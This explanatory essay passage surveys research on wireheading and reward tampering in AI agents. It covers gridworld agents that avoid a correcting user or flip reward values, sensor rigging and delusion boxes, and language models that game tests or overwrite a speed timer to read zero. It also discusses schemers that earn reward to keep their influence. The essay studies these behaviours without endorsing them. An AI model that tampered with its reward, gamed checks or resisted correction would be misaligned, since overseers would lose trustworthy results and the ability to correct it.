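$$R=\theta_{\text{diamond}}\times(\text{diamonds in the area})+\theta_{\text{rock}}\times(\text{rocks in the area}).$$

The designers want diamonds, but the agent initially values rocks at +1 and diamonds at −1. A user standing in the grid corrects these values if the agent passes by. The agent can also flip either value by stepping on a particular tile.

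Suppose there are two rocks, each worth +1, and one diamond, worth −1. An ordinary reward-maximiser changes the diamond's value to +1, brings in all three objects and receives 3 per step. The remedy is to have the agent score its predicted future with the reward function it has when it makes the decision, an idea that Everitt and colleagues trace to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. An agent deciding at step $k$ then maximises $\sum_t R(S_t;\Theta_k)$ instead of $\sum_t R(S_t;\Theta_t)$, where $S_t$ is the state of the grid at step $t$ and $\Theta_t$ is the pair of object values at that step. By the starting values, two rocks are worth 2 and all three objects are worth only 1, so the agent would score lower if it changed the diamond's value and brought the diamond in.

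How this agent treats the user depends on whether it considers how a new reward function would change its later actions. If it does, it foresees that after a correction it would bring in only the diamond, which is worth −1 by its starting values, so it avoids the user. If it plans as though its current reward function will always control its actions, it neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles. It keeps collecting rocks until it happens to pass the user, then switches to diamonds.

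Planning in this way makes the ignorant agent careless in the 2016 paper, but here it makes the agent easy to correct. Everitt and colleagues accept that designers have to choose between an agent that protects its reward function from accidents and one that lets people change it. Neither agent flips the values for its own gain, however capable it is. The agent that foresees the effects of a change needs intelligence to see why it shouldn't flip the values, while the agent that ignores those effects has no incentive to.

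These results require the reward function to be private, which means it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could read the reward function, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that it would cooperate, much as in Omohundro's example of advertising a desire for revenge. The results also require the reward to depend only on the state of the world, not on the agent's values at the time.

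An agent that preserves its reward function may still tamper with the function's inputs. In a second grid, the agent can see only four nearby tiles and can add fake diamonds to its view. The existing reward function counts the fakes as real, so an agent that preserves this function still has a reason to add them.

To remove that incentive, Everitt and colleagues adopt a proposal from Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012). The agent uses its past actions and observations to build a model of the world, then calculates utility from the state of the model, so its observations matter only as evidence. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs, which he can't see but believes are resting in the kitchen. He wants them to be happy, and seeing a film of happy dogs wouldn't satisfy that wish, because he knows that it is a film.

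He tested the idea on a small mathematical world with three on-off variables. The agent can observe two of them, but the third is hidden. All three follow a fixed pattern, except that at each step there is a 1% chance that one of them takes the wrong value. The agent gets a utility of 1 whenever its action matches the hidden variable. It can also replace its observations with any values it likes, which gives it a simple delusion box. With accurate observations, it can work out the hidden variable every time. After one faked observation it is right only 99% of the time, and if it keeps faking, its accuracy falls towards 50%. Faking therefore lowers its expected utility, so the agent chooses not to do it.

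This works because the agent needs information. Hibbard noted that in a world without randomness, an agent with an accurate model would no longer need to observe anything, so undistorted observations would have no special value to it. He also relied on examples rather than proving a general theorem about such agents. The method requires an accurate model too, though Hibbard argued in his 2013 note that an agent with a bad one would have simpler problems than wireheading, such as shooting itself because it mistook a pistol for a hair dryer.

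Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, write the contrast between the two kinds of agent as follows:

$$V_{\text{reward}}(a)=\sum_{s,r}B(s\mid a)\,B(r\mid s)\,r\qquad\qquad V_{\text{utility}}(a)=\sum_{s}B(s\mid a)\,u(s)$$

$B(s\mid a)$ is the probability the agent gives to action $a$ leading to state $s$, and $B(r\mid s)$ is the probability of observing reward $r$ in that state. The observed reward $r$ doesn't appear in the second formula, so an agent that follows it gains nothing by faking a reward. In the chess example, a moderately intelligent reward-maximiser tries to win, and a sufficiently intelligent one rigs its sensors. An agent whose utility depends on the position on the board doesn't switch to rigging its sensors as it becomes more intelligent.

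This approach requires someone to write down $u$. That may be manageable for chess, but it is much harder for a goal such as making people happy, especially if the agent's model of the world is a neural network that its designers can't read. Everitt and Hutter therefore propose that the agent should treat its reward as evidence about an unknown utility function. This doesn't help on its own, because the simplest version of the agent can plant evidence that its goal is easy to satisfy. They prove that it therefore assigns every action the same value as an ordinary reward-maximiser does.

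They fix this by allowing only actions after which the agent's prediction of its reward agrees with its beliefs about the goal. Suppose the possible rewards are −1, 0 and 1, and a chess agent has no idea which positions are good, so its beliefs about the goal give a reward of 1 a probability of one in three. If it rigged its sensor, it would predict a reward of 1 with near certainty. These probabilities don't match, so the rule forbids rigging the sensor even though nobody listed it as tampering. The paper leaves open how to give an agent beliefs that reliably match its predictions when it hasn't tampered.

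### Too dim, or bright enough to refuse

The writer Brian Tomasik (2014) suggests that wireheading might be uncommon at every level of ability, because agents are either not intelligent enough to know how to do it or intelligent enough to see that it would defeat their current goals. He argues that whether an agent wireheads depends on when it evaluates the change. An agent that uses the utility function it will have afterwards can install one that approves of the change, while an agent that evaluates the change beforehand, with its current function, can't secure approval so easily. He calls the argument speculative and says that he has heard of real AI systems that wireheaded.

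The claim leaves out agents that are clever enough to make a change but not clever enough to foresee its effects. *Preference stability* acknowledges such agents, which might want to preserve their goals without understanding which modifications would do so. Suppose that an agent wireheads if it finds a tempting change and fails to foresee the effect on its goals, and that these two events are independent. With some invented figures:

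| Agent | Finds the change | Foresees the effect | Wireheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dim | 10% | 10% | 9% |
| Middling | 80% | 40% | 48% |
| Bright | 99% | 99% | 1% |

The risk of wireheading rises and then falls as intelligence increases, but only if the agent learns to find changes before it learns to foresee their effects. If the middling agent's two figures were swapped, its risk would be 8%, and there would be no dangerous middle stage.

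An agent seems more likely to find a way to change itself before it can foresee the effects, which is the dangerous order. Finding a change can take no understanding, as in Tomasik's example of a light-seeking robot that stays pressed against a lightbulb forever. To foresee how an edit to its code would alter its later behaviour, an agent needs a good model of itself. Design also matters. Tomasik points out that an animal running from a predator can't decide to believe that it is relaxing on a beach, because its brain has no wiring for editing its beliefs directly. An AI system with access to its own files might have no such protection.

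An agent that wireheaded at the middling stage wouldn't necessarily stop if it became more intelligent. Once the item-making machine has adopted a goal that a rigged counter satisfies, it will judge any proposed repair by the new goal. Greater intelligence would then make it better at protecting the counter. The fall in risk therefore applies to agents that become more intelligent with their original goals intact. Schmidhuber told Tomasik that the agents that don't wirehead will be the ones that survive. That may be true, but it would also mean that looking only at survivors overestimates how many agents resisted.

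### When some parts improve faster than others

The discussion so far has assumed that all of an agent's abilities improve together. In *Superintelligence and wireheading*, Stuart Armstrong divides an agent into parts that interpret evidence, suggest plans, predict results, evaluate those results and make the final decision. If only some of these parts improve, an agent that values outcomes in the world might still wirehead.

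Suppose the deciding part's job is to choose plans that the evaluating part rates highly. If it became very good at predicting the ratings, it could choose actions that lead to inflated ratings later, or that rewire the evaluating part. It would then have a reason to protect the rewired part to keep the ratings high. The utility function would still refer to the world, but the deciding part would be treating the function's output as a reward.

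A commenter on Armstrong's post asked why anyone would train the deciding part to care about future ratings. If it only has to choose the best plan available now, it gains nothing from corrupting later evaluations. The evaluating part would also have to approve any plan to rewire it, and it should score such a plan badly. The commenter thought Armstrong had described a general engineering problem, in which designers replace one component and the rest no longer work well with it.

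This is a good answer to the idea that the deciding part would scheme over time, but a simpler version of the problem remains. Suppose the evaluating part badly overrates one plan in a million. An agent that considers ten plans will almost never find an overrated one, but an agent that considers ten million will find about ten, and their inflated ratings will tend to put them at the top of its list. Some might be plans to tamper with the agent's own goals, overrated because the evaluating part missed the harm. More powerful search therefore makes such an agent less safe unless its evaluation also improves.

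### Goals that change without a decision

Gandhi is offered a pill and can refuse it, but an agent's goals can also change without such a choice. *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, by Herd, Read and colleagues, describes two ways this can happen. In motivation drift, the agent gradually comes to value new things, as when people learn to like mushrooms. In representation drift, its values stay the same but its understanding of the world changes, as when someone who wants to protect pets decides that cows are pets too. The paper also describes two deliberate kinds of change, in which an agent edits either its motivations or its representation of the world to make its goals easier to meet.

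Measures against one kind of change can make another worse. Fixing an agent's goals permanently prevents motivation drift, but the agent may interpret those goals differently as it learns. A machine built to make diamonds, defined as a certain arrangement of carbon atoms, might misapply the definition once it learned about quarks. A machine built to make people happy might conclude that the best way was to give them heroin by force. People seem partly protected from this because their values spread to related things. Someone who helped the poor for religious reasons will often keep helping them after losing their faith. But values that spread this way can also spread to imitations, so an agent that likes fluffy rabbits may come to value simulated ones.

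Goal preservation addresses part of this problem. An agent that currently wants real rabbits will reject a plan to make itself count simulated ones, for the same reason that the item-making machine leaves its counter alone. If its concept of a rabbit already includes simulations, it is still pursuing its current goal, but that goal was badly defined. Herd and colleagues therefore recommend defining goals so that simulations can't satisfy them. Gradual drift is harder to deal with because each step is a small, apparently sensible piece of learning, and the agent may never face a decision that it recognises as a change of goal.

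They also doubt that agents will always judge changes by their predicted effects on the world. Predicting those effects takes far more computation than relying on what has brought reward before, and people do it for only some of their decisions. Herd and colleagues suggest a compromise in which an agent guides its thoughts with quick learned values but fully predicts the effects of an action, including any change to itself, before approving it. Even a full prediction does not protect against wireheading if the agent's present goals include pleasure or reward for its own sake. People have learned that new pleasures are good, so they can want a future containing a powerful new pleasure because of values they already have.

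An agent might also corrupt its goals by knowingly taking a risk. Suppose the item-making machine is considering an upgrade that would let it make 1,000 items a year instead of 100. Over ten years, it would make 1,000 items without the upgrade and 10,000 if the upgrade succeeded. If the upgrade failed, the machine would lose its goal and make none. A machine that maximises the expected number of items should accept the upgrade if the chance of success is above 10%, even if it would probably lose its goal. For a smaller upgrade, to 110 items a year, the chance of success would have to be above about 91%.

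The machine would do better still to check beforehand whether the upgrade is safe, perhaps by trying it on a copy. Omohundro expected agents to study themselves in detail before modifying themselves for this reason. More intelligence would make such checks more reliable, but it would also make larger upgrades possible, and the machine should be willing to take a greater risk to its goal for a larger upgrade.

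## What training by reward makes an agent want

An agent has a reason to capture its reward signal if it cares about the signal, but a reason to refuse if it cares about the world. Predicting whether it will wirehead therefore requires knowing which of these training makes it care about. Designers who train a neural network by reward adjust it many times so that it scores better. They don't write a goal into it, so any goals it ends up with are a by-product of those adjustments.

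### How credit assignment works

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, explains the process using the example of someone who goes for pizza with friends after work:

1. The person takes a bite, and the taste triggers reward in the brain.
2. Credit assignment identifies which recent thoughts and decisions led to the reward.
3. It strengthens them, so they become more likely in similar situations.

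The person might be thinking that it will be fun to see friends, that the pizza shop is nearby, or that it is time to take out a wallet. None of these thoughts is about reward, so the person becomes keener on pizza and friends rather than on reward. If the person had instead been thinking that pizza would activate their reward circuitry, that thought would get some of the credit, and they would become slightly more inclined to act for the sake of reward. Turner regards this as the most direct route to wireheading.

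His second example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. One of the simplest training methods, called REINFORCE, changes the robot's network after each action by

$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s).$$

Here $\theta$ is the set of adjustable numbers in the network, $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability the policy gives action $a$ in situation $s$, $R$ is the reward that followed, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. The last factor is the direction of change that makes the action more likely, and the reward determines how far to go in that direction. The reward appears in the training rule, but the policy doesn't need to represent it. A robot can learn the rule "if there is rubbish ahead, grab it" without learning that a button exists.

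Turner therefore suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater". Suppose the robot learns about the button and considers pressing it. It can predict that pressing the button would make it more likely to do so again. But training has strengthened its thoughts about rubbish, and it has never acted to strengthen its own thoughts, so this prediction gives it no reason to press.

### Turner's argument

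The argument has four premises:

1. Reward strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it.
2. Early in training, those thoughts are mostly about the task.
3. The agent therefore comes to value things connected with the task before it understands its reward.
4. Once it does understand its reward, an intelligent agent sees that capturing it would change these values, and protects them.

The fourth premise applies the goal-preservation argument to values that come from training. Turner concludes that reward will not be a trained agent's main goal, though he expects intelligent agents to value it to some extent. He defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward, which is a much stronger condition than reward-seeking.

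Turner rejects the common argument that training should produce agents that pursue high reward because it selects for high reward. The same reasoning would prove that humans pursue the spread of their genes, because evolution selected for that, and mostly they don't. Training also selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects for reaching red objects too. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a game level. The agent learned to run to the right rather than to look for the coin.

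Textbook theorems guarantee that certain learning methods find the policy that collects the most reward. One such method, value iteration, keeps a table of how good each situation is and repeatedly updates each entry using the best situation reachable from it. Turner imagines a very rewarding drug on the other side of the world. Suppose the drug is worth 1,000 points and 100 steps away, and each step of delay reduces a reward by 1%. After 100 rounds of updating, the drug contributes about 366 points to the value of the agent's present location. An ordinary life that earns one point per step forever is worth only 100, so the agent sets off for the drug.

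These guarantees require the learner either to try every action or to know in advance where each one leads. Turner points out that a real robot that tried every action would soon destroy itself, so designers won't build one that explores like that. A robot that never presses its reward button doesn't get reinforced for pressing it. If the robot might press the button by accident early on, Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can predict the consequences.

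In 2023, Turner added a note restricting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly, as REINFORCE does. He has long accepted that AIXI would wirehead, because it is a reward-maximiser by definition, but he doesn't think training makes real systems more like AIXI. An agent that doesn't want reward may still interfere with it. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, remarked that the robot would probably want to control the button anyway, to stop anyone from changing its values.

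Turner's own example also raises a difficulty about people. He guesses in a footnote that most people, unless very hungry, would prefer the pleasure of pizza without the pizza to pizza without the pleasure. He doesn't equate pleasure with the brain's reward signal, but the guess suggests that experience itself can be an important goal for an agent that learns from reward. Experience may matter much less when the choice involves a friend or a child rather than a slice of pizza.

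### Objections to the premises

The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments on Turner's essay that premise 2 may not hold for long. Once a system understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to bring reward will tend to score higher than trying to complete the task, so training should favour the first policy over time. The two policies score the same only if the reward matches the task perfectly, which Christiano called an extremely strong condition. He also thought humans were weak evidence for Turner's argument, because much about human goals, such as the fear of death, might not come from learning by reward.

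Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, defended a weaker version of Turner's claim. In the first few training examples, reward and task completion may match closely enough that the agent comes to like one, the other or both. If it likes completing the task and becomes intelligent enough to understand its position, it can avoid situations where it would get reward without completing the task, just as Byrnes avoids addictive drugs. On this view, intelligence lets an agent control what it explores and so keep values that the reward would otherwise have changed.

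Lukas Finnveden objected that this works only if the differences are rare and easy to foresee. It might work if the agent could gain extra reward only by seizing the reward system. But an agent that learns from human ratings could do slightly better on almost every task by thinking about what the rater will like. It can't avoid those situations without avoiding its training altogether. This is a strong objection to the idea that the agent will keep valuing only the task, though adjusting work to suit a rater still falls far short of taking control of the ratings.

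Wei Dai suggested how an agent that receives its reward as an input could become interested in the signal. A curious agent will wonder what the number is, notice that its own behaviour affects it, and eventually ask whether to raise it. Even if the agent decides not to at first, a small change that reversed the decision would bring more reward, and training might produce that change. Pope replied that training can't favour a change because of reward it would bring later. A policy-gradient method learns from actions the agent has taken, so the agent has to act on a decision to raise the number at least once before reward can strengthen that decision.

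Matthew Gray, who posts as Vaniver, argued that the network might already have a weak tendency to pursue reward, which training would strengthen as soon as it helped. Turner answered that the agent's earlier habits could leave little for this tendency to add. If an agent already grabs every lollipop it sees, thinking about the reward they bring won't get it any more lollipops. Pope is right that the agent has to act first, and Gray is right that a weak tendency may be enough. Whose account better fits a real training run depends on how often the agent thinks about reward at the start and how much it still has to gain from doing so.

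Richard Ngo questioned the distinction between wanting reward for its own sake and wanting it as a means to something else. If everyone agrees that an agent will find reward useful, it is at least plausible that the agent will come to value reward in itself. People often can't tell which of their own desires are means and which are ends.

Premise 4 also has a problem, because an agent that protects its values may have a reason to pursue reward. An example from one discussion of the essay is an agent that likes raspberries but knows that its trainers give more reward for blueberries. If training strengthens whatever the agent was doing when the reward came, eating blueberries will teach it to like them, so it should avoid them to keep its tastes. If training instead compares whole policies and keeps those with the highest total reward, the agent should eat the blueberries, because otherwise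 a policy with different tastes will replace it. Jacob Cannell found the first case strange, since an agent that can foresee how training will change it can also foresee the reward, and should eat the blueberry. Turner replied that people knew vices were self-reinforcing long before they knew anything about the brain's reward circuits.

Another comment described a scenario that Turner accepted as a plausible version of his view. In this scenario, training on human approval first gives an agent honest habits. The agent then realises that tricking people would also earn approval, and avoids trickery so that training won't strengthen it. Daniel Filan, who co-wrote the 2016 paper on agents that rewrite themselves, doubted this because training also rewards trying new things, and an agent with that habit may try a little manipulation. Turner thought the habit would become more selective, just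 as he is curious about mathematics and art but not about a life of crime.

### Learners that plan

*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (Byrnes, 2021) argues that reward won't necessarily become the goal of a model-based learner, which uses its predictions to choose actions. Byrnes considers a learner that can't use the true reward function to score an imaginary plan. It can only estimate the plan's value from the rewards it has experienced so far, and these estimates act as its desires.

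He pictures this as an agent with a little demon in its head. The agent understands the world and pursues its desires. The demon understands nothing, but whenever the reward differs from what the agent's desires predicted, it edits those desires to reduce the difference. If the agent values something at 10 points and the reward is −5, the demon makes whatever the agent was thinking about less desirable. The whole system tends towards higher reward, while the agent wants whatever the demon's edits have made attractive so far.

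Some of the demon's edits could attach to the idea of reward itself. Byrnes distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, which is a desire for more reward if nothing else has to be given up, from a strong one, in which reward is all that the agent cares about. He thinks almost everyone has a weak drive and almost nobody has a strong one. A strong drive would require credit never to have gone to anything else, whereas food, friendship and much besides all receive some. He names three factors that affect whether a drive to wirehead appears:

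- **Timing.** If credit goes mainly to what the agent had in mind just before an unexpected reward, it will tend to miss the reward signal, which arrives at the same moment as the surprise.
- **Which predictor came first.** Credit moves only when a prediction is wrong. A child learns that sweets are good, and the prediction is then accurate. When the same person later learns that sweets cause certain signals in the brain, there is no error left to make those signals attractive. Byrnes calls this "finders keepers".
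- **Prior bias.** The learning method may be quicker to give credit to simple patterns in the senses than to abstract ideas. This should make a score displayed on a screen easier to desire than a signal that the agent knows about only from theory.

In the 2026 slides by de Font Reaulx, a mouse hears a sound and then gets cheese worth 1 point. The prediction error is the reward plus the value of the new situation, minus the value of the old one, $\delta=[r+V(s')]-V(s)$. The first time, the error is 1, so the sound gains a value of 1. The next time, the error is 0, so a light that came on with the sound would gain no value.

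Finders keepers also offers a way to gauge how much Christiano's objection matters. Suppose the agent predicts reward by adding up the credit of every idea that applies, then changes the credit of each of those ideas by a tenth of the prediction error. "Task done" already has 10 points of credit when the agent forms the idea "grader satisfied". While the two always go together, the prediction is correct and the new idea stays at 0. Then the grader mistakenly gives 10 points for a task that isn't done. The agent predicted 0, so "grader satisfied" gains 1 point. On the next ordinary tasks, the agent starts by predicting 11 points, which is 1 too many, and both ideas lose credit until "task done" settles at 9.5 and "grader satisfied" at 0.5.

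Each further mistake moves another 5% of the remaining credit away from "task done", if there are enough ordinary tasks in between. After 14 mistakes, the agent values satisfying the grader more than doing the task. If the agent had started with both ideas, each would have begun with 5 points. The head start therefore protects task values only if the agent learns its reward concept late and the grader rarely makes mistakes.

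An agent trained by reward develops desires from the rewards it has received, not from what it knows about other rewards. Byrnes is sure that cocaine would cause very intense feelings, but imagining taking it leaves him mostly indifferent because he has never tried it. In *The technical alignment problem*, a chapter he revised in January 2026, he counts this kind of mismatch, between how attractive a plan seems and the drives it would actually set off, as a failure of "inner alignment". But the mismatch also protects against wireheading, because desires that perfectly predicted reward in every situation, including ones the agent had never tried, would lead it to wirehead.

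### Two networks and two levers

The writer Gwern argues that Turner's claim still fails when restricted to model-free training, because such training can produce a policy that does its own planning. His example is a machine with two levers, only one of which gives a reward.

First, REINFORCE trains a feed-forward network that receives no input and can only choose the left or right lever. Only the left lever gives a reward, so the network learns to choose left. Training then stops and the reward moves to the right lever. The network keeps choosing left indefinitely, although it never gets another reward. If training starts again, it slowly learns to choose right, and it will be just as slow to adjust after the next swap. This network fits Turner's description, because reward shaped its behaviour and it isn't trying to get any.

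The second network is trained the same way, but it is recurrent, meaning that it has a memory, and it receives a record of its past rewards. When the levers swap, it pulls the wrong one about five times, gets no reward and abruptly switches to the other, though nobody has adjusted the network in the meantime. It has learned to treat missing rewards as evidence that the levers have swapped.

The number of failures the network needs before switching levers depends on how often the good and bad levers swap. Suppose the good lever gives a reward 80% of the time and the bad one 20%. A failure is then four times as likely if the levers have swapped as if they haven't. If the chance of a recent swap starts at 1 in 500, four failures in a row raise it to about 34% and five to about 67%. To get the most reward, the network should therefore switch after the fifth failure.

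| Network | What it receives | After a swap, with no further training |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | Nothing | Keeps pulling the old lever |
| Recurrent | Its past rewards | Switches after about five failures |

If the network also received an input showing which lever gives reward, it could learn to switch levers without failing first. Gwern compares this with evolution, which can't plan but produced people who can. He adds that the reverse also happens, in that once the recurrent network has solved the problem, a designer could replace it with a one-line rule that changes levers after enough failures.

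The example shows that a model-free training method can produce more than habits. It doesn't show that the recurrent network would choose reward over a task, because the task is to pull the lever that gives the reward. But if someone added a third lever that overwrote the score with a higher number, nothing in the network's training would make it treat that lever as cheating. To start favoring it, the network would only need to try it, or to have learned from similar machines that new levers are worth trying.

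The training also has to include swaps. A recurrent network that had only been rewarded for choosing the left lever could ignore its memory and keep choosing left. A network learns to track reward when fixed habits fail and past rewards help predict what will work next. The unfamiliar video games in Cohen's argument also meet these conditions.

Some systems search for reward explicitly, so this question doesn't arise for them. In best-of-$n$ sampling, for example, a language model writes several answers, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. Turner suspects the important factor is how much of a system's computation goes into searching while it runs.

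### Better planners and stricter optimisation

Seth Herd, the cognitive neuroscientist who co-wrote *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, thinks that more capable planners, including people, will optimise future reward more strictly. He grants that people don't look like reward-maximisers. They die for others, and they usually say they would refuse to enter an experience machine, an imaginary device that would give them a simulated life of perfect experiences. Herd explains this by saying that people do optimise reward, but badly.

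Herd argues that people estimate a plan's future reward by imagining a few vivid outcomes and roughly averaging how good each one feels. When someone considers the experience machine, the grief of the family left behind is so vivid that it outweighs thousands of pleasant days that are harder to picture. Someone who could add everything up accurately would give those days their full weight and be more likely to enter. Herd expects the same of any model-based system that makes decisions reasonably well. He presents this as theory, not as an experimental finding. He is less sure what it implies for wireheading, because an agent would have to plan for a long time before it could wirehead safely, and its other motives would affect those plans.

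Another participant in the discussion replied that some very rational and capable people reject reward when it conflicts with what they care about most. They argued that even if more intelligent people did tend slightly towards hedonism, that wouldn't make reward the true target of human choice. Similarly, if intelligent people tended to prefer classical music to pop, classical music wouldn't be the goal of all musical taste, and an intelligent pop fan wouldn't be making a mistake. The participant also doubted that committed hedonists are especially sophisticated, because many don't realise that other people value things differently.

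Herd's prediction depends on why a person pictures outcomes vividly. If a parent pictures a child's grief to estimate how bad the parent will feel, a more accurate estimate could favour the machine, because the machine would prevent that feeling. More accurate prediction makes the machine look worse to a parent who pictures the grief because the child matters. The two parents differ in the same way as Everitt and colleagues' hedonistic and realistic agents, so better planning alone doesn't determine whether a person will choose the machine. We can't tell from a refusal which kind of parent someone is unless that person knew and believed what they would feel afterwards.

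### Language models and varied training

Large language models learn about reward before reinforcement learning begins, because they are first pretrained to predict enormous amounts of text, including discussions of reward and of AI systems that pursue it. Turner's essay assumed that agents start without this knowledge. He had argued that reward-seeking would have to begin early in training, before an agent had learned what reward was. His follow-up, *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, withdraws that argument because training could strengthen a language model's thoughts about reward from the start of reinforcement learning.

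He now considers a reward-optimising AI more likely than he did in 2022, for two further reasons. A model might learn from its training text that clever AI systems always seek reward, and act the same way. It would also be easy to deliberately make a model prioritise reward, perhaps just by telling it to. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimiser by itself. He would count himself wrong if a published result showed a model interfering with its reward signal to raise it and, across varied tasks, choosing a higher signal without completing the task over completing the task without the signal in more than 70% of cases.

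Turner also denies that the cheating seen so far contradicts him. He classes nearly all of it as specification gaming, such as writing down the expected answers to a set of software tests instead of solving the problem. A commenter cited a model that was supposed to make a program run faster and instead overwrote the timer to read zero. Byrnes regarded the timer as an input to the reward, like a camera. By Armstrong's definition this is wireheading, because a timer is a narrow channel for measuring speed, though the model's goal may have been only to pass the test, not to increase the reward signal.

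Other commenters disagreed about whether models would pursue the reward signal itself. One thought that some current models want to "solve the task" in a sense closer to the grader's criteria than to the user's wishes, but wouldn't short-circuit their reward if they could. Another found it quite plausible that AI systems would care about the literal reward, and suspected that people avoid drugs largely because drugs are a poor way to get reward over a lifetime. A third doubted that a model would ever discover how to overwrite its reward in a commercial training system, because it would first have to stumble on a chance to do so.

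According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025), a motive gains influence in training if the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. A model that wants reward does well by this standard. So does a schemer, which has a different long-term goal and earns reward to keep its influence. A patchwork of narrower motives, each suited to some of the training tasks, can do equally well. All three can behave identically in training. *Fitness-Seekers* (Redwood Research, 2026) argues that anyone who finds reward-seekers plausible should also take several closely related motives seriously.

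In one of their examples, a model wants a high reward figure in its log files rather than the reward used in training. If it edits the logs without changing the reward used in training, training doesn't strengthen this motive. But if it can't edit the logs, the best way to raise the figure is to do well at the tasks, and training then strengthens the motive. Training can therefore build up a desire to wirehead in a model that has never had the chance to do so.

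Mallen and Shlegeris think a patchwork of narrow motives has a weakness in unfamiliar situations. If none of the narrow motives applies but the model knows what would score well, training strengthens the more general motive that used this knowledge. The weakness disappears if developers use only a few kinds of reward, because one narrow motive for each is enough. What a model was like before training also matters. Many current models don't learn some forms of cheating that training would have rewarded, because they never try them.

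*Physics of RL* (2026) turns the point about variety into a simple mathematical model. Let $p$ be the probability that the AI reasons about its reward on a given attempt. Its expected reward is then

$$p\,s_{\text{seek}}+(1-p)\,s_{\text{local}},$$

where $s_{\text{seek}}$ is its average reward when it reasons this way and $s_{\text{local}}$ is its average when it relies on skills specific to the task. As *Physics of RL* sets it up, each of these three quantities follows an S-shaped curve as training pushes it up or down. The initial push towards reward-seeking is proportional to $p(1-p)(s_{\text{seek}}-s_{\text{local}})$, and the push to improve the local skill is proportional to $(1-p)\,s_{\text{local}}(1-s_{\text{local}})$.

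Suppose the AI reasons about reward on one attempt in a thousand, and its average reward is 0.8 when it does and 0.5 when it doesn't. The push towards reward-seeking is about 0.0003 and the push towards local skill is about 0.25, roughly 800 times stronger. The AI will probably become so good at the task that thinking about reward stops giving it an advantage before the habit can spread. This is very close to Turner's account.

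Now suppose the AI trains in 1,000 different environments. If local skills don't transfer between them, each still gets a push of 0.25. If reward-seeking transfers completely, its pushes add up to about 0.3, and it can spread before the local skills catch up. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs, and in the simulations this relationship is a nearly straight line on a logarithmic plot. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates a similar "rich-get-richer" effect, in which a model's tendencies before reinforcement learning strongly affect how it turns out.

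The result depends heavily on reward-seeking transferring better than other skills. A commenter pointed out that arithmetic and careful reasoning also transfer well, and an AI that thinks about its grader may still need task-specific skills to score well. Nobody has yet measured how well each of these transfers in a large training run. The model also concerns reasoning about reward, which is a much weaker condition than being willing to take control of the reward signal.

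People disagree about how well today's language models fit the description. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* argues that a model that always sought reward would be less trustworthy in everyday use than current models are. A critic of that view thinks evidence of reward-seeking is growing across models. Both could be right if models think about the grader mainly when they believe they are being graded.

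### When each prediction follows

Turner's prediction follows if an agent first acquires task values and then understands what would change them before it experiences captured reward. That requires a grader whose mistakes are rare or avoidable, and an agent that seldom thinks about reward at the start and has some control over what it explores. Under these conditions, greater intelligence helps the agent protect its values and makes it less likely to wirehead.

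Several conditions can lead to the opposite prediction. Designers can build the agent to search for the highest predicted reward. They can train it in many changing environments where tracking reward is the only skill that always helps, as with the recurrent network. They can also use a grader that often rewards the wrong thing when the agent already has the concept of a grader. Or the agent can stumble on a way to tamper with its reward, be rewarded for it and do it again. Greater intelligence then helps the agent find ways to get reward, including by tampering with the signal.

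Current language models know about reward before training by reward begins, and they train on many tasks with imperfect graders. Both conditions favour reward-seeking. But the models can rarely reach the reward signal itself during training, and a model that has never captured its reward has not been directly reinforced for doing so. There is therefore more reason to expect them to think about their graders than to expect them to wirehead. The selection argument is also little help in predicting what a model will do once it starts to examine its own motives. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the work of Mallen and Shlegeris, concedes that their account leaves out reflection and deliberation. Turner expects an intelligent agent to use that kind of reasoning to consider the reward button and decide not to press it.

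## Brain stimulation and addictive drugs in animals and people

Animals and people also learn from rewards, and some have had something like the reward button that Turner imagines. Since 1954, experimenters have let rats, mice and a few human patients stimulate their own brains. People have been taking drugs that act on the same reward systems since long before then.

### Rats that could stimulate their own brains

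Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reviewed the experiments that followed his discovery with Milner. Without current, a rat in a small box stepped on the pedal about 25 times in the first hour because the pedal was next to the only opening. When each press sent current to a rewarding part of its brain, it pressed at least 200 times. The rate depended on the electrode's position and reached 7,000 presses an hour at one site in the midbrain. In an early survey of 76 positions, stimulation at 36 made rats come back for more, at 11 made them avoid the pedal, and at 29 had no effect on motivation.

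Olds also put the pedal at the end of a maze, because a rat in a bare box might press it out of compulsion. Hungry rats learned the route for stimulation almost as fast as others did for food. Their first run of the day, before any current, took over 100 seconds on the first day and about 12 on the fourth, so they evidently remembered the reward and went to get it. Rats also crossed an electrified grid to reach the pedal, and well-fed rats endured far more painful shocks for stimulation than rats that hadn't eaten for 24 hours endured for food.

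One rat with an electrode in its hypothalamus pressed the stimulation pedal more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate. Stimulation nearer the front of the brain seemed to satisfy rats eventually. A rat with an electrode in the septal area pressed 1,000 times a day whether it had the pedal for one hour or the whole day.

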